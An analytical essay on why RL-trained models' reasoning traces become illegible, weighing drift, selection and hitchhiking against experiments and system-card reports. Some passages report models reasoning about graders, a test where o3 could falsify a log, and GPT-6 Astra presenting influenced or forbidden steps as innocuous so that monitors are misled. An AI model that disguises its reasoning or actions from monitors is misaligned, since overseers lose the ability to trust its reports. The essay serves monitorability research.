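Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable detection and quantification of selective forces in language change*, avoid that assumption. Their method uses the Wright–Fisher model to find the population size and strength of selection that make the observed series most probable. It then compares this fit with the best fit under drift alone, and simulates 1,000 drift-only series to test whether the difference is too large for chance. An approximation called Beta-with-Spikes makes this practical and allows for forms that have died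 out or taken over completely.

When Guerrero Montero and colleagues reanalysed the 36 verbs under three groupings, 28% of the older test's results failed its check for normality. The new method doesn't need that check, and it also estimates the strength of selection. Using it, they found fairly clear selection for regular forms of "burn" and "spill", two verbs for which Ahern and colleagues hadn't been able to reject drift. The choice of grouping still affected the results. Guerrero Montero and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which some changes are inherently hard to classify.

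The method can also estimate when selection changed. In Spanish texts, it dated spelling reforms fairly accurately from word frequencies alone. In a training run, it might detect when a new length penalty started to affect the wording.

### Testing checkpoints

Unlike with historical texts, a researcher can generate as many traces as needed from each checkpoint, on the same problems, and can repeat the whole training run with another seed. Feder and colleagues found that samples of 500 gave accurate results, while samples of 100 or fewer made the test too conservative. Measuring token probabilities directly, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids sampling noise, but the result then depends on a fixed set of traces.

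The length of training matters more than the number of checkpoints. With σ = 0.01 and s = 0.0005, the expected *t* is about $\sqrt{T/400}$ for a run of $T$ steps, however often the developer saves the model. A run of 1,600 steps gives a *t* of about 2, which is borderline. Pooling sixteen runs of that length with different seeds would give about 8. Feder and colleagues similarly pooled repeated experiments to test yeast populations.

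The researcher also has to choose competing forms that serve the same purpose, such as "so" and "thus", or a full sentence and its clipped version. Semantic shift is harder to test because, as Karjus and colleagues warn, the meanings of the competing forms have to stay the same. For "watchers", the researcher would have to count references to graders and measure what share use that word. A string of unrelated tokens has no obvious competitor, so the researcher could only compare its presence with its absence.

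The learning rate, the problems and the share of groups that give a signal also change during training, and all of them affect how strongly chance moves the wording. Nishino (2013), in *Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies*, deals with changing population size in genetics by using other genes as a reference. Here, the reference could be pairs of ordinary words with no plausible effect on reward. Many optimisers also carry part of each update over into the next, so checkpoints only a few steps apart would make chance movements look steadier than they are.

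Testing thousands of words will produce false positives. If 10,000 word pairs were all drifting, a significance threshold of 0.05 would flag about 500 of them as selected. Choosing the words from one set of seeds and testing them on another would be safer. Runs with the same clipping rule but random rewards would show how much of any steady push toward particular words comes from the algorithm itself.

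### Predictions

| Observation | Neutral drift | Directional selection | Hitchhiking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of a form from its start, without an anchor | Typically grows with √*t* | Grows with *t* until the benefit runs out | Grows while the reasoning it accompanies spreads, then stops |
| KL divergence of the affected wording | Grows roughly with *t* | Grows roughly with *t*² at first | Can grow with *t*² at first, then levels off |
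| Repeated runs with different seeds | Different forms, spread out gradually | The same forms, unless a useful form is rare at the start | Mostly the same forms, if the starting model already links them to good reasoning |
| Frequency increment test | Usually doesn't reject drift | Rejects drift if the run is long enough | Can reject drift, so doesn't separate it from selection |
| Fixed anchor from the start | Limited spread, with no shared offset | Limited spread around a shared offset | A shared offset is possible |
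| Anchor on the form alone, added late | The form reverts at no cost in reward | The form mostly reverts and reward falls | The form mostly reverts at no cost in reward |
| Removing the form from a trace | No loss of accuracy | Loss of accuracy | No loss of accuracy, unless the model has since learned to use it |

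## Whether drift grows with training and whether separate runs drift alike

Neutral drift should move repeated training runs in different directions, while selection should move them mostly in the same direction. Under both, an unanchored run should move further from ordinary language as training goes on. A full test would need several seeds and readability scores at many checkpoints. Sullivan and Koller have several seeds but no series of checkpoints. OpenAI has published a record of some words across checkpoints, but only for one run.

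### Thirty small training runs

Sullivan and Koller used three small base models (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B), which had learned only to continue text. They trained each model on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems with written solutions, using outcome-only reinforcement learning with the DAPO variant of GRPO and, separately, supervised fine-tuning on the written solutions. After searching for the best settings, they repeated each combination of model and method with five seeds, giving 30 runs in total.

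School maths is easy for current models but hard for models this small, so it served as a low-compute stand-in for a difficult new task.

The untrained models tended to answer the question and then invent and answer new ones until they reached the limit of 256 tokens. The reward counted only the last answer, so Sullivan and Koller also checked the first answer to see how often a model could already solve the problem.

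| Model | Untrained, first answer right | Untrained, last answer right | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% |

The two untrained columns count different attempts, so they can be added. Before training, Qwen could solve about 61% of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement under reinforcement learning came from learning to stop after the first answer. Llama could solve only 8% and Gemma 3%, so they had to learn most of what they needed. Sullivan and Koller therefore treat the task as familiar to Qwen and new to the other two.

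### Guessing the answer from part of a trace

Sullivan and Koller measured readability as a proxy for a model's distance from human language, which nobody can calculate directly. They cut off each trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and asked three other small chat models to guess the answer it was leading to without seeing the question. A guess counted as right if it matched the trained model's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

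Another test of mutual readability used the four sibling models as readers. These models were trained from the same starting model by the same method, but with different seeds.

Sullivan and Koller made each comparison twice, because a more accurate model might write clearer traces for that reason alone. They first compared the best checkpoint of every run, then replaced the better-scoring method's checkpoints with ones that scored about the same as the other method's. The table gives the area between the two readability curves. A negative number means that traces from reinforcement learning were harder to read than those from fine-tuning.

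| Readers | Checkpoints | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other chat models | Best | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Other chat models | Matched scores | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Siblings | Best | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Siblings | Matched scores | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

These areas seem to count each cutoff as one unit. Otherwise, +0.56 would mean an average difference of more than 60 percentage points across all cutoffs, including those where the readers have almost no information. If each cutoff does count as one unit, Llama's −0.24 is a small effect, an average difference of less than 3 points, or about 6 if it all comes from the last four cutoffs. Llama's lower accuracy under reinforcement learning doesn't explain this difference, because matching the scores didn't shrink it.

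The sample traces are also much milder than anything from o3. After reinforcement learning, Llama wrote stiff sentences such as "The number of Siobhan's jewels is 23", and sometimes got the steps or labels wrong. Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25, and Llama wrote this as "2 - 25 = 23". In a problem given to Gemma, Lily has 50 friends and Amy has 20 more. Gemma gave Lily 100 friends, added 20, and correctly answered that they have 120 between them.

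Fine-tuning could produce less readable reasoning than reinforcement learning. On a problem about a traffic jam, one fine-tuned Gemma trace contains both "10 - 15 = 5" and "15 - 15 = 5" before giving the right answer, 5, while the trace from reinforcement learning is easier to follow.

The test measures more than clarity. A clear trace that leaves its main calculation to the last sentence will score badly, because the readers never see that sentence. The chat models may also have learned from solutions written like those in GSM8K, which would give the fine-tuned traces an advantage. Sullivan and Koller argue that three different readers are unlikely to have drifted from human language in the same way, so averaging them should roughly approximate human language. Averaging reduces the effect of each reader's quirks, but not of habits they share.

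Sullivan and Koller also tested whether the models used their traces. They gave each model a trace of similar length from a different problem and measured how probable its original answer remained. In one Llama run trained by reinforcement learning, the probability fell by 0.69 on average. So the model depended on the trace's content, though this doesn't show that it depended on the unusual wording.

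### Did the seeds drift apart?

Sullivan and Koller conclude from the negative sibling scores that each Llama and Gemma run developed its own way of writing. They warn that a model may be a poor monitor of another model's reasoning even when both were trained on the same data.

The simple model of training shows why sibling readers are useful. With only random pushes of the size used earlier, two runs typically each move 0.4 from the start after 1,600 steps and end up about 0.57 apart (√2 times as far, because they move independently). Adding the steady push puts each run about 0.9 from the start but leaves them 0.57 apart. A run should therefore be further from its siblings than from ordinary language under drift, but closer to its siblings under strong selection.

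The published comparison doesn't quite test this. The fine-tuned siblings had all imitated the same written solutions, so we should expect them to read one another's reasoning easily. Siblings from reinforcement learning could do this less well even if they had all moved in the same direction.

It is more useful to compare how much the traces gain when siblings replace the outside readers. Llama's traces from reinforcement learning trailed the fine-tuned ones by 0.24 with outside readers but by only 0.17 with siblings, so the switch helped the reinforcement learning traces by 0.07 more. This difference is 0.13 at matched scores. For Gemma, it is 0.08 without matching and 0.04 at matched scores.

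All four are positive, which suggests that the runs shared at least some habits. That fits selection or hitchhiking better than pure drift, though I wouldn't put much weight on it.

The differences are small, each combines the errors of two tests, and the two groups of readers had different prompts and abilities. A cleaner test would give the same traces to a run's siblings and to an untrained copy of the model.

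In other experiments, some of the same odd tokens recurred across seeds in runs with unusually random sampling, which also suggests that runs with different seeds can drift alike. Even if the Llama and Gemma runs did diverge, random drift in neutral words may not be the cause. Selection can also make runs diverge when a useful form is rare at the start.

### Why Qwen's traces stayed readable

Qwen's result fits Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis that new language is a by-product of learning new behaviour. Qwen could already do most of the maths, so reinforcement learning could raise its reward without changing how it reasoned. Outside readers found its traces about as easy to read as the fine-tuned ones, and its siblings found them much easier, probably because all five runs kept the habits of the model they started from. The reinforcement learning siblings were also better at maths than the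 fine-tuned ones, but they kept most of their reading advantage (+0.39) at matched scores.

Pure neutral drift doesn't predict this. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma drifted less than Llama because it rarely succeeded and so had little to learn from. By that reasoning, Qwen should have had plenty of groups with both right and wrong answers, and its neutral wording should have drifted at least as much as Llama's. But the size of the updates may also have differed, since each model used its own best setting from a search that covered a fifty-fold range of learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.00005.

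The task was familiar to only one of the three models, Qwen, so some other difference between Qwen and the other two could also explain the result. Training the same model on one familiar task and one new task would distinguish between these explanations. The comparison with fine-tuning also doesn't show how much Qwen's readability changed from its starting point, since both methods could have changed it by the same amount.

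### Growth over time

Sullivan and Koller chose checkpoints by their scores, so their results don't show how readability changed during a run. The reinforcement learning runs were also short, lasting one or two passes through the training problems. Sullivan and Koller used a single dataset and no model larger than 1.5 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that the drift they found is far from the illegibility of some frontier models.

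The Qwen results hint at how readability changes during training, because the table compares two checkpoints from each Qwen reinforcement learning run with the same fine-tuned models. The sibling figure was 0.39 for the lower-scoring checkpoint and 0.56 for the best one, while the figure for outside readers was nearly the same for both. If the lower-scoring checkpoint came earlier, as seems likely, the runs became easier for one another to read as training continued. Part of that could be due to better maths, but we would expect the opposite if the runs were drifting apart.

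The series for language mixing is longer. In the small model whose checkpoints Li and colleagues examined, the share of responses that mixed languages rose from 25% to 100% in 1,800 steps. Despite the size of this rise, the frequency increment test doesn't reject drift (*t* about 1.9, *p* about 0.14). The share jumped by 41 points, fell by 8, and then climbed again, and five intervals are too few to tell such an uneven rise from chance.

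### The vocabulary of o3

The most detailed record of changing vocabulary in a frontier model is Schoen and Nitishinskaya's study of o3, which OpenAI and Apollo Research published in March 2026.

The researchers tracked the words "watchers", "scoreboard", "aggregator" and "reward" in traces from five test environments. All four became more common during training and increasingly referred to something outside the scenario, such as whoever might be grading the model.

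Under pure drift, a single word's meaning can trend in one direction for a long time by chance. But random changes to different words are independent, so the words should take on different new meanings rather than move towards the same subject.

The way the researchers found the words weakens this argument. They identified unusual words through extensive manual review while studying how the model reasoned about grading and oversight. Such a search will tend to find words that have moved towards those subjects and miss words that have moved elsewhere. A fairer test would choose the words at an early checkpoint, before anyone knew which would change.

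"Reward" is an ordinary word for the subject, but it changed in frequency in the same way as the stranger words. The model was reasoning about oversight more often, which alone would make any word for oversight more common. So the consistent direction of change may be due mainly to the topic.

In the test where o3 could falsify a log, mentions of oversight increased while the number of reasoning tokens stayed roughly constant, both per attempt and per message. If pressure to be brief had caused the increase, the traces should have become shorter.

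That argues against compression, though not conclusively. A model could fit more reasoning into the same number of tokens, and counting the reasoning steps in each trace would test for this. The length figures also come from one environment, while the vocabulary figures combine all five.

The larger limitation is that this is one run. If another run with a different seed also adopted "watchers", that would suggest selection or a shared habit from earlier training, whereas a different word, such as "judges" or "the panel", would suggest chance.

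In newer models, reasoning about grading and monitoring doesn't always become more common during training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that it became much rarer in some test suites and stayed at a steady low rate in others. On the training problems, it rose slightly overall but varied widely between datasets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a slight rise on training problems, with variation between datasets.

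### Foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex

The language-mixing figures for OpenAI's models come from tests by Apollo Research, which OpenAI reports in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Model | Reasoning tokens in non-Latin script | Roughly one token in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 6,250 |
| GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha | 0.012% | 8,300 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 180 |

The rate fell slightly from GPT-5 to the GPT-5.2 version and then rose about 46-fold. Gradual drift from one model to the next wouldn't normally produce this pattern. A change in training data or methods seems a more likely cause, but the figures don't identify one. They also cover only finished or nearly finished models, so they don't show whether the rate grew during training. Because they count only non-Latin scripts, they exclude any switch into Spanish or French.

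The foreign words often made sense in context, which fits both explanations. Neutral drift could produce such substitutions if the two words worked equally well, and selection could produce them if the foreign word were shorter or more precise.

The foreign words were more common when the model's reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. A loop can contain many tokens, so loops can raise the average rate. If 1% of reasoning tokens were in loops, and half of those were in non-Latin script, the loops alone would give a rate of 0.5%. GPT-5.3-Codex might therefore mix languages more in its normal reasoning, or it might just get stuck in loops more often. Separate rates for looping and normal text would settle this.

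### Comparing finished models

If illegibility grew with the amount of reinforcement learning, more capable models might be harder to read. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested 12 open models with a method similar to Sullivan and Koller's. From 84,396 traces, they selected those for problems that all 12 models had solved. They gave parts of these traces to two weak models, which had to continue the reasoning to the correct answer.

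More accurate models tended to write traces that helped the weak models less, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after adjusting for length). GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, at 81%, but ranked 11th of 12 for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the next most accurate, at 70%, and ranked first. A strong model's trace can also be unhelpful to a weak model because it skips steps, even if nothing in it is strange. The 12 models also differ in size, data and training methods, so the correlation is weak evidence of what happens as one model trains for longer.

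OpenAI's recent system cards report monitorability, meaning how well a second model can identify what the first one did from its trace. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 were about equally monitorable. GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter traces that left out evidence the monitor needed, including more traces that were empty or nearly empty.

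In most of the environments OpenAI examined, the gap largely closed when the traces were long and of similar length, but it remained in two. In one, a patient suggests a diagnosis, and Astra's trace gives reasons for agreeing that look independent even when the suggestion has influenced its answer. In the other, on some impossible coding tasks, Astra was more likely to describe a forbidden workaround as an ordinary reorganisation of the code. A person could read these traces easily and still be misled, so lower monitorability is not evidence that Astra's language had drifted.

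Astra's traces show how much freedom a model can have in its wording. When OpenAI told it to alternate capital and small letters throughout its reasoning on a physics question, it did so and still chose the right answer. In traces of about 1,000 tokens, it followed instructions like this 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and this ability increased during reinforcement learning. Neutral drift requires that a model can change its wording without losing reward, and on some questions Astra clearly can. But Astra changed its style because the prompt told it to, so this isn't evidence that its style would drift without such an instruction.

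## Whether the unreadable text helps the model

If selection is the explanation, unreadable text spreads because it earns more reward than what the model would otherwise have written. Showing that a model does worse when its strange sentences are deleted doesn't establish this, because the model might have done even better with ordinary sentences in their place. Deletion compares the text with no text, whereas GRPO compares each rollout with others on the same problem. Jose's study of illegible traces is the best-known attempt to measure the benefit, though he no longer defends parts of it.

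### Jose's experiments

Jose tested 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, without the usual multiple-choice options. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3-235B and six Claude models. The other four included DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained further to make R1. GPT-4o scored the traces for illegibility, giving higher scores to text that was harder to follow.

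Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible traces, then returned to clear prose for its answer. DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote illegibly, so Jose attributed the illegibility to reinforcement learning. Traces usually started out readable and got worse. The middle of one R1 trace about a chemistry problem reads "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2", where the composer's name has apparently replaced the end of "benzyne". Harder questions also produced more illegible text, even after Jose adjusted for trace length.

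He then ran two tests of whether the strange text was useful to QwQ. In the first, he cut each trace where its illegibility score reached 6, gave the readable beginning back to the model and made it answer immediately. He reports a 53% drop in accuracy in the paper's abstract and a 36% increase in incorrect answers in his online summary. These figures can describe the same result, because the first is the change in right answers and the second is the change in wrong ones. If QwQ normally got 40 questions in 100 right, a 53% drop would leave 19, and wrong answers would rise from 60 to 81, an increase of 35%.

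In the second test, Jose sampled 100 responses to each question and checked whether the readable ones were right more often. The readable responses did better on some questions and the unreadable ones did better on others. The average correlation between readability and correctness was 0.061. Jose concluded that QwQ made some use of its unreadable text, but that it was generally no more effective than ordinary language. He favoured vestigial reasoning as the explanation, in which the odd tokens help only indirectly.

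The second test comes closer to testing the selection account, because 100 responses to one question are much like a very large GRPO group. But a correlation of 0.061 is large enough to matter for selection. Suppose half the responses to a question are illegible and half of all responses are correct. The correlation then corresponds to success rates of about 53% and 47%. Under the covariance rule, the average push is 0.03 per update. Added up over about 34 updates in groups of eight, this would equal the typical total change from chance. Taken at face value, the positive sign means that readable traces did slightly better, so selection would work against the illegible ones.

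The correlation doesn't establish cause, though. QwQ may write badly when it has already gone wrong, in which case the bad writing does no harm. QwQ had also finished training, so a way of writing that helped it earlier might no longer make any difference.

### Cutting a trace also removes reasoning

A more basic problem with Jose's first test is that cutting a trace at the first illegible passage also removes any readable reasoning after it and forces the model to answer before it has finished. Accuracy could therefore fall sharply even if the illegible text were useless.

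The size of this effect depends on the problem. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), cutting the last segment of a trace saved 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%. Cutting 67.4% of the tokens lowered it by 8.6 points. But a model that scores 92.8% is working on problems that are easy for it, and it may reach the answer long before it stops writing. It is more likely to need the whole trace on hard science questions, so the cut alone might still explain QwQ's loss, even though that loss looks too large when compared with these results.

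A fair control would cut readable traces on the same questions at the same points. If accuracy fell just as much, the illegible text would have contributed no more than ordinary text does. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes a protocol that provides part of this control. It compares the first, middle and last parts of a trace with a random selection of the same length, and separately tests whether the model needs a particular step. It also gives the shortened traces to a second, non-reasoning model to check that the result doesn't depend on which model reads them.

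An edited trace is also unfamiliar to the model, but Jose cites earlier work in which training on paraphrased traces reduced performance by about 3 to 4%, far less than the loss he found.

### R1 through another provider

Jose accessed R1 through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to companies that host open models. Targon handled the R1 requests. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had often used R1 and found its traces fluent even on hard questions. The gibberish in Jose's paper looked more like the output of a badly configured server, which can make a model lapse into "token soup", words that seem almost randomly chosen from its vocabulary.

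To check this, *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (nostalgebraist, 2026) reran Jose's code on the same 100 questions, with three attempts at each, but used a different host, Novita. Both hosts appear to have served R1 with its weights rounded to 8 bits.

| | Targon (Jose) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
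| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5, and the three that scored 5 contained only awkward phrasing and dense chemical notation. If we treat the roughly 300 attempts as independent, fully correct answers rose by only about one standard error, but incorrect answers fell by about three. So R1 did better when it wrote readably, whereas we'd expect it to do worse if the gibberish had been an efficient code.

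The improvement was largest on questions where Targon's traces had been least legible. On questions with an average illegibility of at least 7, Targon's answers were wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because it uses only questions on which Targon's three attempts happened to go badly, and a second set of attempts through Targon would probably have done somewhat better too.

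Jose replied that the re-run was "pretty convincing" evidence that bad server configurations had contaminated his results. He agreed that the paper doesn't support some of its claims, and said he should have compared the accuracy of different hosts before choosing one. He had also heard that the grader gave high illegibility scores to some reasoning that was readable but hard to follow.

He still defends the two tests on QwQ as evidence that models get some use out of illegible reasoning, and he tentatively thinks the Qwen results depend less on the host. He also argues that illegible text could help a model reach the right answer and still be worse than readable text. nostalgebraist accepts that distinction and claims only that the gibberish didn't help compared with readable reasoning. nostalgebraist also suspects, but hasn't tested, that it didn't help compared with stopping early.

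The main consequence for the three accounts is that R1's gibberish may not need a training explanation, because a faulty server can produce it from a well-trained model. This also weakens the comparison with DeepSeek-V3, since R1's illegible traces were part of the evidence that reinforcement learning was responsible. 1a3orn tried to reproduce the results and read hundreds of traces from other open models, but didn't find unintelligible text that seemed to arise naturally.

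### Resampling instead of cutting

There is a way to measure what a piece of text contributes without deleting anything or forcing an early answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stop a trace just before a step and let the model finish it many times. They then do the same from just after the step. If *V* is the success rate from before the step and *Q* is the success rate from after it, the step's contribution is

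$$A = Q - V$$

This closely matches what training responds to. For a strange string that the model writes with probability *p* at a given point, the expected push on the string is *pA* divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If *A* is positive, the string does better than what the model would typically write there, and selection favours it. If *A* is zero, any spread must come from chance or from the string's tendency to follow successful reasoning. Du and colleagues mostly count a completion as a success if it reaches the model's original answer, right or wrong, but a test of selection should count only correct answers.

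The method was applied to ordinary traces from small Qwen3 models, with 50 completions at each step. In one trace, two steps both began "Alternatively, maybe" and suggested looking for an error. One had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the other caught a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. Steps with a clear effect were rare. Other models that tried to identify them from the text did better than a simple baseline but far worse than was possible, especially in traces that ended correctly.

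That result applies to much of the evidence, because researchers often conclude that gibberish is useless from reading it. If capable models can't reliably tell which readable steps matter, a researcher's impression that an unreadable step doesn't matter is weak evidence.

Nobody appears to have used this method on strange strings, and doing so would take many samples. With 50 completions on each side and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of *A* is 10 percentage points. Pooling results from 100 places where the model writes the same word would reduce it to 1 point, which is small enough to detect effects that could matter over a long training run.

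### Traces that matter less as accuracy rises

Sometimes the whole trace contributes little, and then no wording in it can earn much reward. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome-only rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle. To measure how much an answer depends on its trace, they cut the trace after each token. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's answer after the first *k* tokens and $p_T$ is its probability after all *T*, their measure is

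$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence, between the two probabilities. A score near zero means the model's answer was effectively fixed before it began to write.

The score fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. On the tasks where traces mattered least, a model trained to answer directly did about as well or better. The traces for these tasks tended to become vague plans without the actual steps, though accuracy could still improve.

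Under these conditions, the model can write almost anything without changing its answer, so neutral drift is least constrained and selection for better reasoning has nothing to act on. The traces that mattered least became vague, but Yu and colleagues don't describe them as turning into gibberish. So text doesn't become unreadable just because it doesn't influence the answer, at least in training runs of this size.

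Yu and colleagues also checked whether a second model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and question together. This agreement fell on 17 tasks but rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. This fits poorly with Sullivan and Koller's suggestion that new language arises when a model has to learn new behaviour, because the traces became easier for another model to use on the tasks where the model learned most. However, a trace could contain plenty of odd wording and still pass this test if it pointed clearly to an answer.

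### Gibberish that leaves accuracy intact

Researchers in SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, deliberately tried to produce illegible reasoning. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, they describe using GRPO on maths problems to train two small Qwen models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's traces. They varied how randomly the models sampled their rollouts, how far the models could move from the starting model, and how long their answers should be.

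The sampling temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. A temperature of *T* raises every token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1.5, a token that was a million times less likely than the leading one becomes only 10,000 times less likely. A vocabulary contains so many such tokens that together they start to appear regularly.

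At 1.5, with a bonus for unpredictable text, several runs on school maths problems mixed correct arithmetic with nonsense, as described earlier, without losing accuracy. In one problem, Carrie wants an 800-dollar phone, can trade in her old one for 240 dollars and earns 80 dollars a week. The model correctly worked out that she needs another 560 dollars, or seven weeks of work, but strings such as "ColumnStyles" and "MethodInfo" interrupted its sentences.

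Runs with different seeds often produced some of the same odd tokens, including "Schedulers", "Illuminate" and a Chinese phrase meaning "doesn't mean". If all tokens started out equally likely, random drift alone would be very unlikely to favor the same few repeatedly out of such a large vocabulary. A shared cause is more likely, such as a tendency in the starting model. The SPAR researchers suggest checking how much probability the starting model assigns to these tokens.

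The bonus makes the result harder to interpret. With it, training rewarded the model for unpredictability as well as for correct answers, so the gibberish may have increased the reward directly. When the researchers removed the bonus or lowered the temperature to 1.3, little or no strange text appeared.

A longer run gives cleaner evidence. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a more varied set of about 64,000 problems at a temperature of 1.5, with no bonus. It eventually wrote some nonsense even when the researchers sampled from it at the normal temperature of 1, so training had changed the model itself. In a problem about walnut trees, it wrote "FFFFFF need to find the total number of walnut trees after planting", with "FFFFFF" in place of "I" or "Next, I". The sentence is still clear to a reader, and the substitution presumably doesn't hurt the model's reasoning either.

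This pattern fits drift or hitchhiking better than selection for useful text. The strange tokens appear mainly where word choice matters least, and the model learned to continue its reasoning despite them. But the researchers judged the tokens useless by reading them and did not test their effect. They propose training one copy of the starting model on the traces as written and another on the same traces with the gibberish deleted, then comparing the two. Each copy would learn from the kind of text it had to write, so neither would have to continue from an unfamiliar, edited trace.

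### Rare tokens in ZAYA1-8B

A similar problem arose in a larger model during ordinary development. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes short bursts of random tokens in the model's traces, such as a single Tibetan character in an otherwise coherent trace about a drawing made of keyboard symbols. The tokens were unrelated to the text before them, and the text after them mostly continued without reference to them.

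At these points, the model's leading choices were sensible, and the most common one was "the". The top three tokens typically had about 70% of the probability, but much of the rest was spread thinly over the vocabulary. Suppose 100,000 tokens each have a probability of 1 in 100 million. Any particular one would almost never appear, but together they have a probability of 1 in 1,000, so a trace of 10,000 tokens would contain about ten of them.

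ZAYA1-8B's developers found that the gibberish tended to reinforce itself because it appeared in successful traces that were rewarded. This is hitchhiking, and it starts when gibberish appears by chance.

Their remedy was min-p sampling, which discards tokens whose probability is too small compared with that of the most likely token. With a threshold of 0.00001, the share of responses flagged for gibberish in their worst checkpoint fell from 19.9% to 0.1%. If the unreadable tokens had helped the model, this change should also have reduced accuracy, so the evidence for hitchhiking would be much stronger if a comparison showed that accuracy did not fall.

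The bursts were more common where the model was already uncertain, perhaps because the problem was hard. That gives a simple explanation for Jose's finding that harder questions produce more illegible text. When the model is uncertain, it spreads probability over more tokens, which makes strange ones more likely whether or not they help.

### Token budgets and rewards for divergence

The SPAR researchers also rewarded the 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers close to a target length, hoping that it would learn to reason in a dense shorthand.

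With a mix of 10-token and 500-token targets, the model shortened its answers to the 10-token problems to about 270 tokens. It got 86.5% of those problems right, compared with 88.8% for the 500-token target. It still wrote normal prose. For the 500-token target, it sometimes invented a second problem to fill the space.

Stronger pressure damaged the reasoning. After about 30,000 problems with a target of 50 tokens, the model mostly stopped doing useful calculations and adjusted its text to hit exactly 50. In one problem, runner A finishes 200 metres in 18 seconds and beats B by 7 seconds. The model wrote that "the difference in their race times is known", gave the margin in metres as 14 instead of 56, and then repeated this. When the researchers lowered the target gradually instead, answers shrank to about 180 tokens and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The reasoning was sometimes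 incoherent but generally legible.

None of these runs produced a working code, which counts against the idea that pressure for brevity readily creates one. The idea could still hold for larger models, where useful shortcuts might appear by chance more often and training could then reinforce them. The reward also penalized small deviations from the target length so heavily that, in long runs, the model gave up correct answers to match it.

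In another set of runs, the researchers reversed the KL penalty to reward the model for moving away from its starting point. At ordinary or high temperatures, the model often solved the problem in clear English and then added a long string of junk. After one correct solution, it repeated an exclamation mark and a dollar sign for hundreds of tokens. This earned the reward for divergence without risking the answer.

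The junk spread by directional selection because it earned reward, but it didn't help the reasoning. So evidence that selection favored strange text isn't enough to show that the text helps a model think. With the same kind of reward at a temperature of 0.3, traces often stayed fully legible after two passes through the problems, presumably because the model rarely sampled any junk to reinforce.

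When the researchers asked the models what their strange tokens meant, the models repeated the solution or talked about something else. nostalgebraist saw something similar when o3 was asked to interpret a phrase made from its own odd vocabulary. It tried word lengths and ciphers, then wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times in a row. These failures are only weak evidence that the tokens do nothing, because a model could use a token without being able to explain it.

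### Filler and extra computation

In the forecasting experiment mentioned earlier, whose logs are lost, a small model wrote gibberish when training forced it to write longer traces. Its traces had begun to shrink, apparently because reasoning didn't help on such hard questions. The traces became complete gibberish with a target of 1,600 tokens, which was about the model's average length before training, so at the start it could write that much in normal prose.

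The sentences in the surviving example are almost grammatical but lose their meaning halfway through, unlike the strings of code in the SPAR runs. The example still ends with a forecast of about 40%. Apparently only the length of this text earned reward, so its wording could drift. The gibberish developed faster at a higher temperature.

Filler could still be useful if it gave the network more computation before the answer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests this with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. Before training, some meaningless text helped it slightly with four-digit multiplication, with dummy Latin raising its accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. The researchers then trained it on such problems for 114 steps, without limiting how much filler it could write.

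Accuracy without filler rose from 42.0% to 66.5% during training, but selection didn't build on the small benefit that filler gave at the start. After training, dummy Latin lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. In a larger test, accuracy was 73.6% with random numbers and 73.2% without them, a difference within the noise. The run was short, at 114 steps, and a model that was already learning to multiply more accurately may have had little left to gain from filler.

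### Unreadable text that does work

Some unreadable text does carry reasoning when developers train a model to use it. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes models that reason in a set of abstract tokens with no prior meaning. Shuffling these tokens reduced accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, so their order carried information. Models in the same paper that reasoned in words scored slightly higher, at 92.6%, and shuffling their words reduced accuracy by 11 points.

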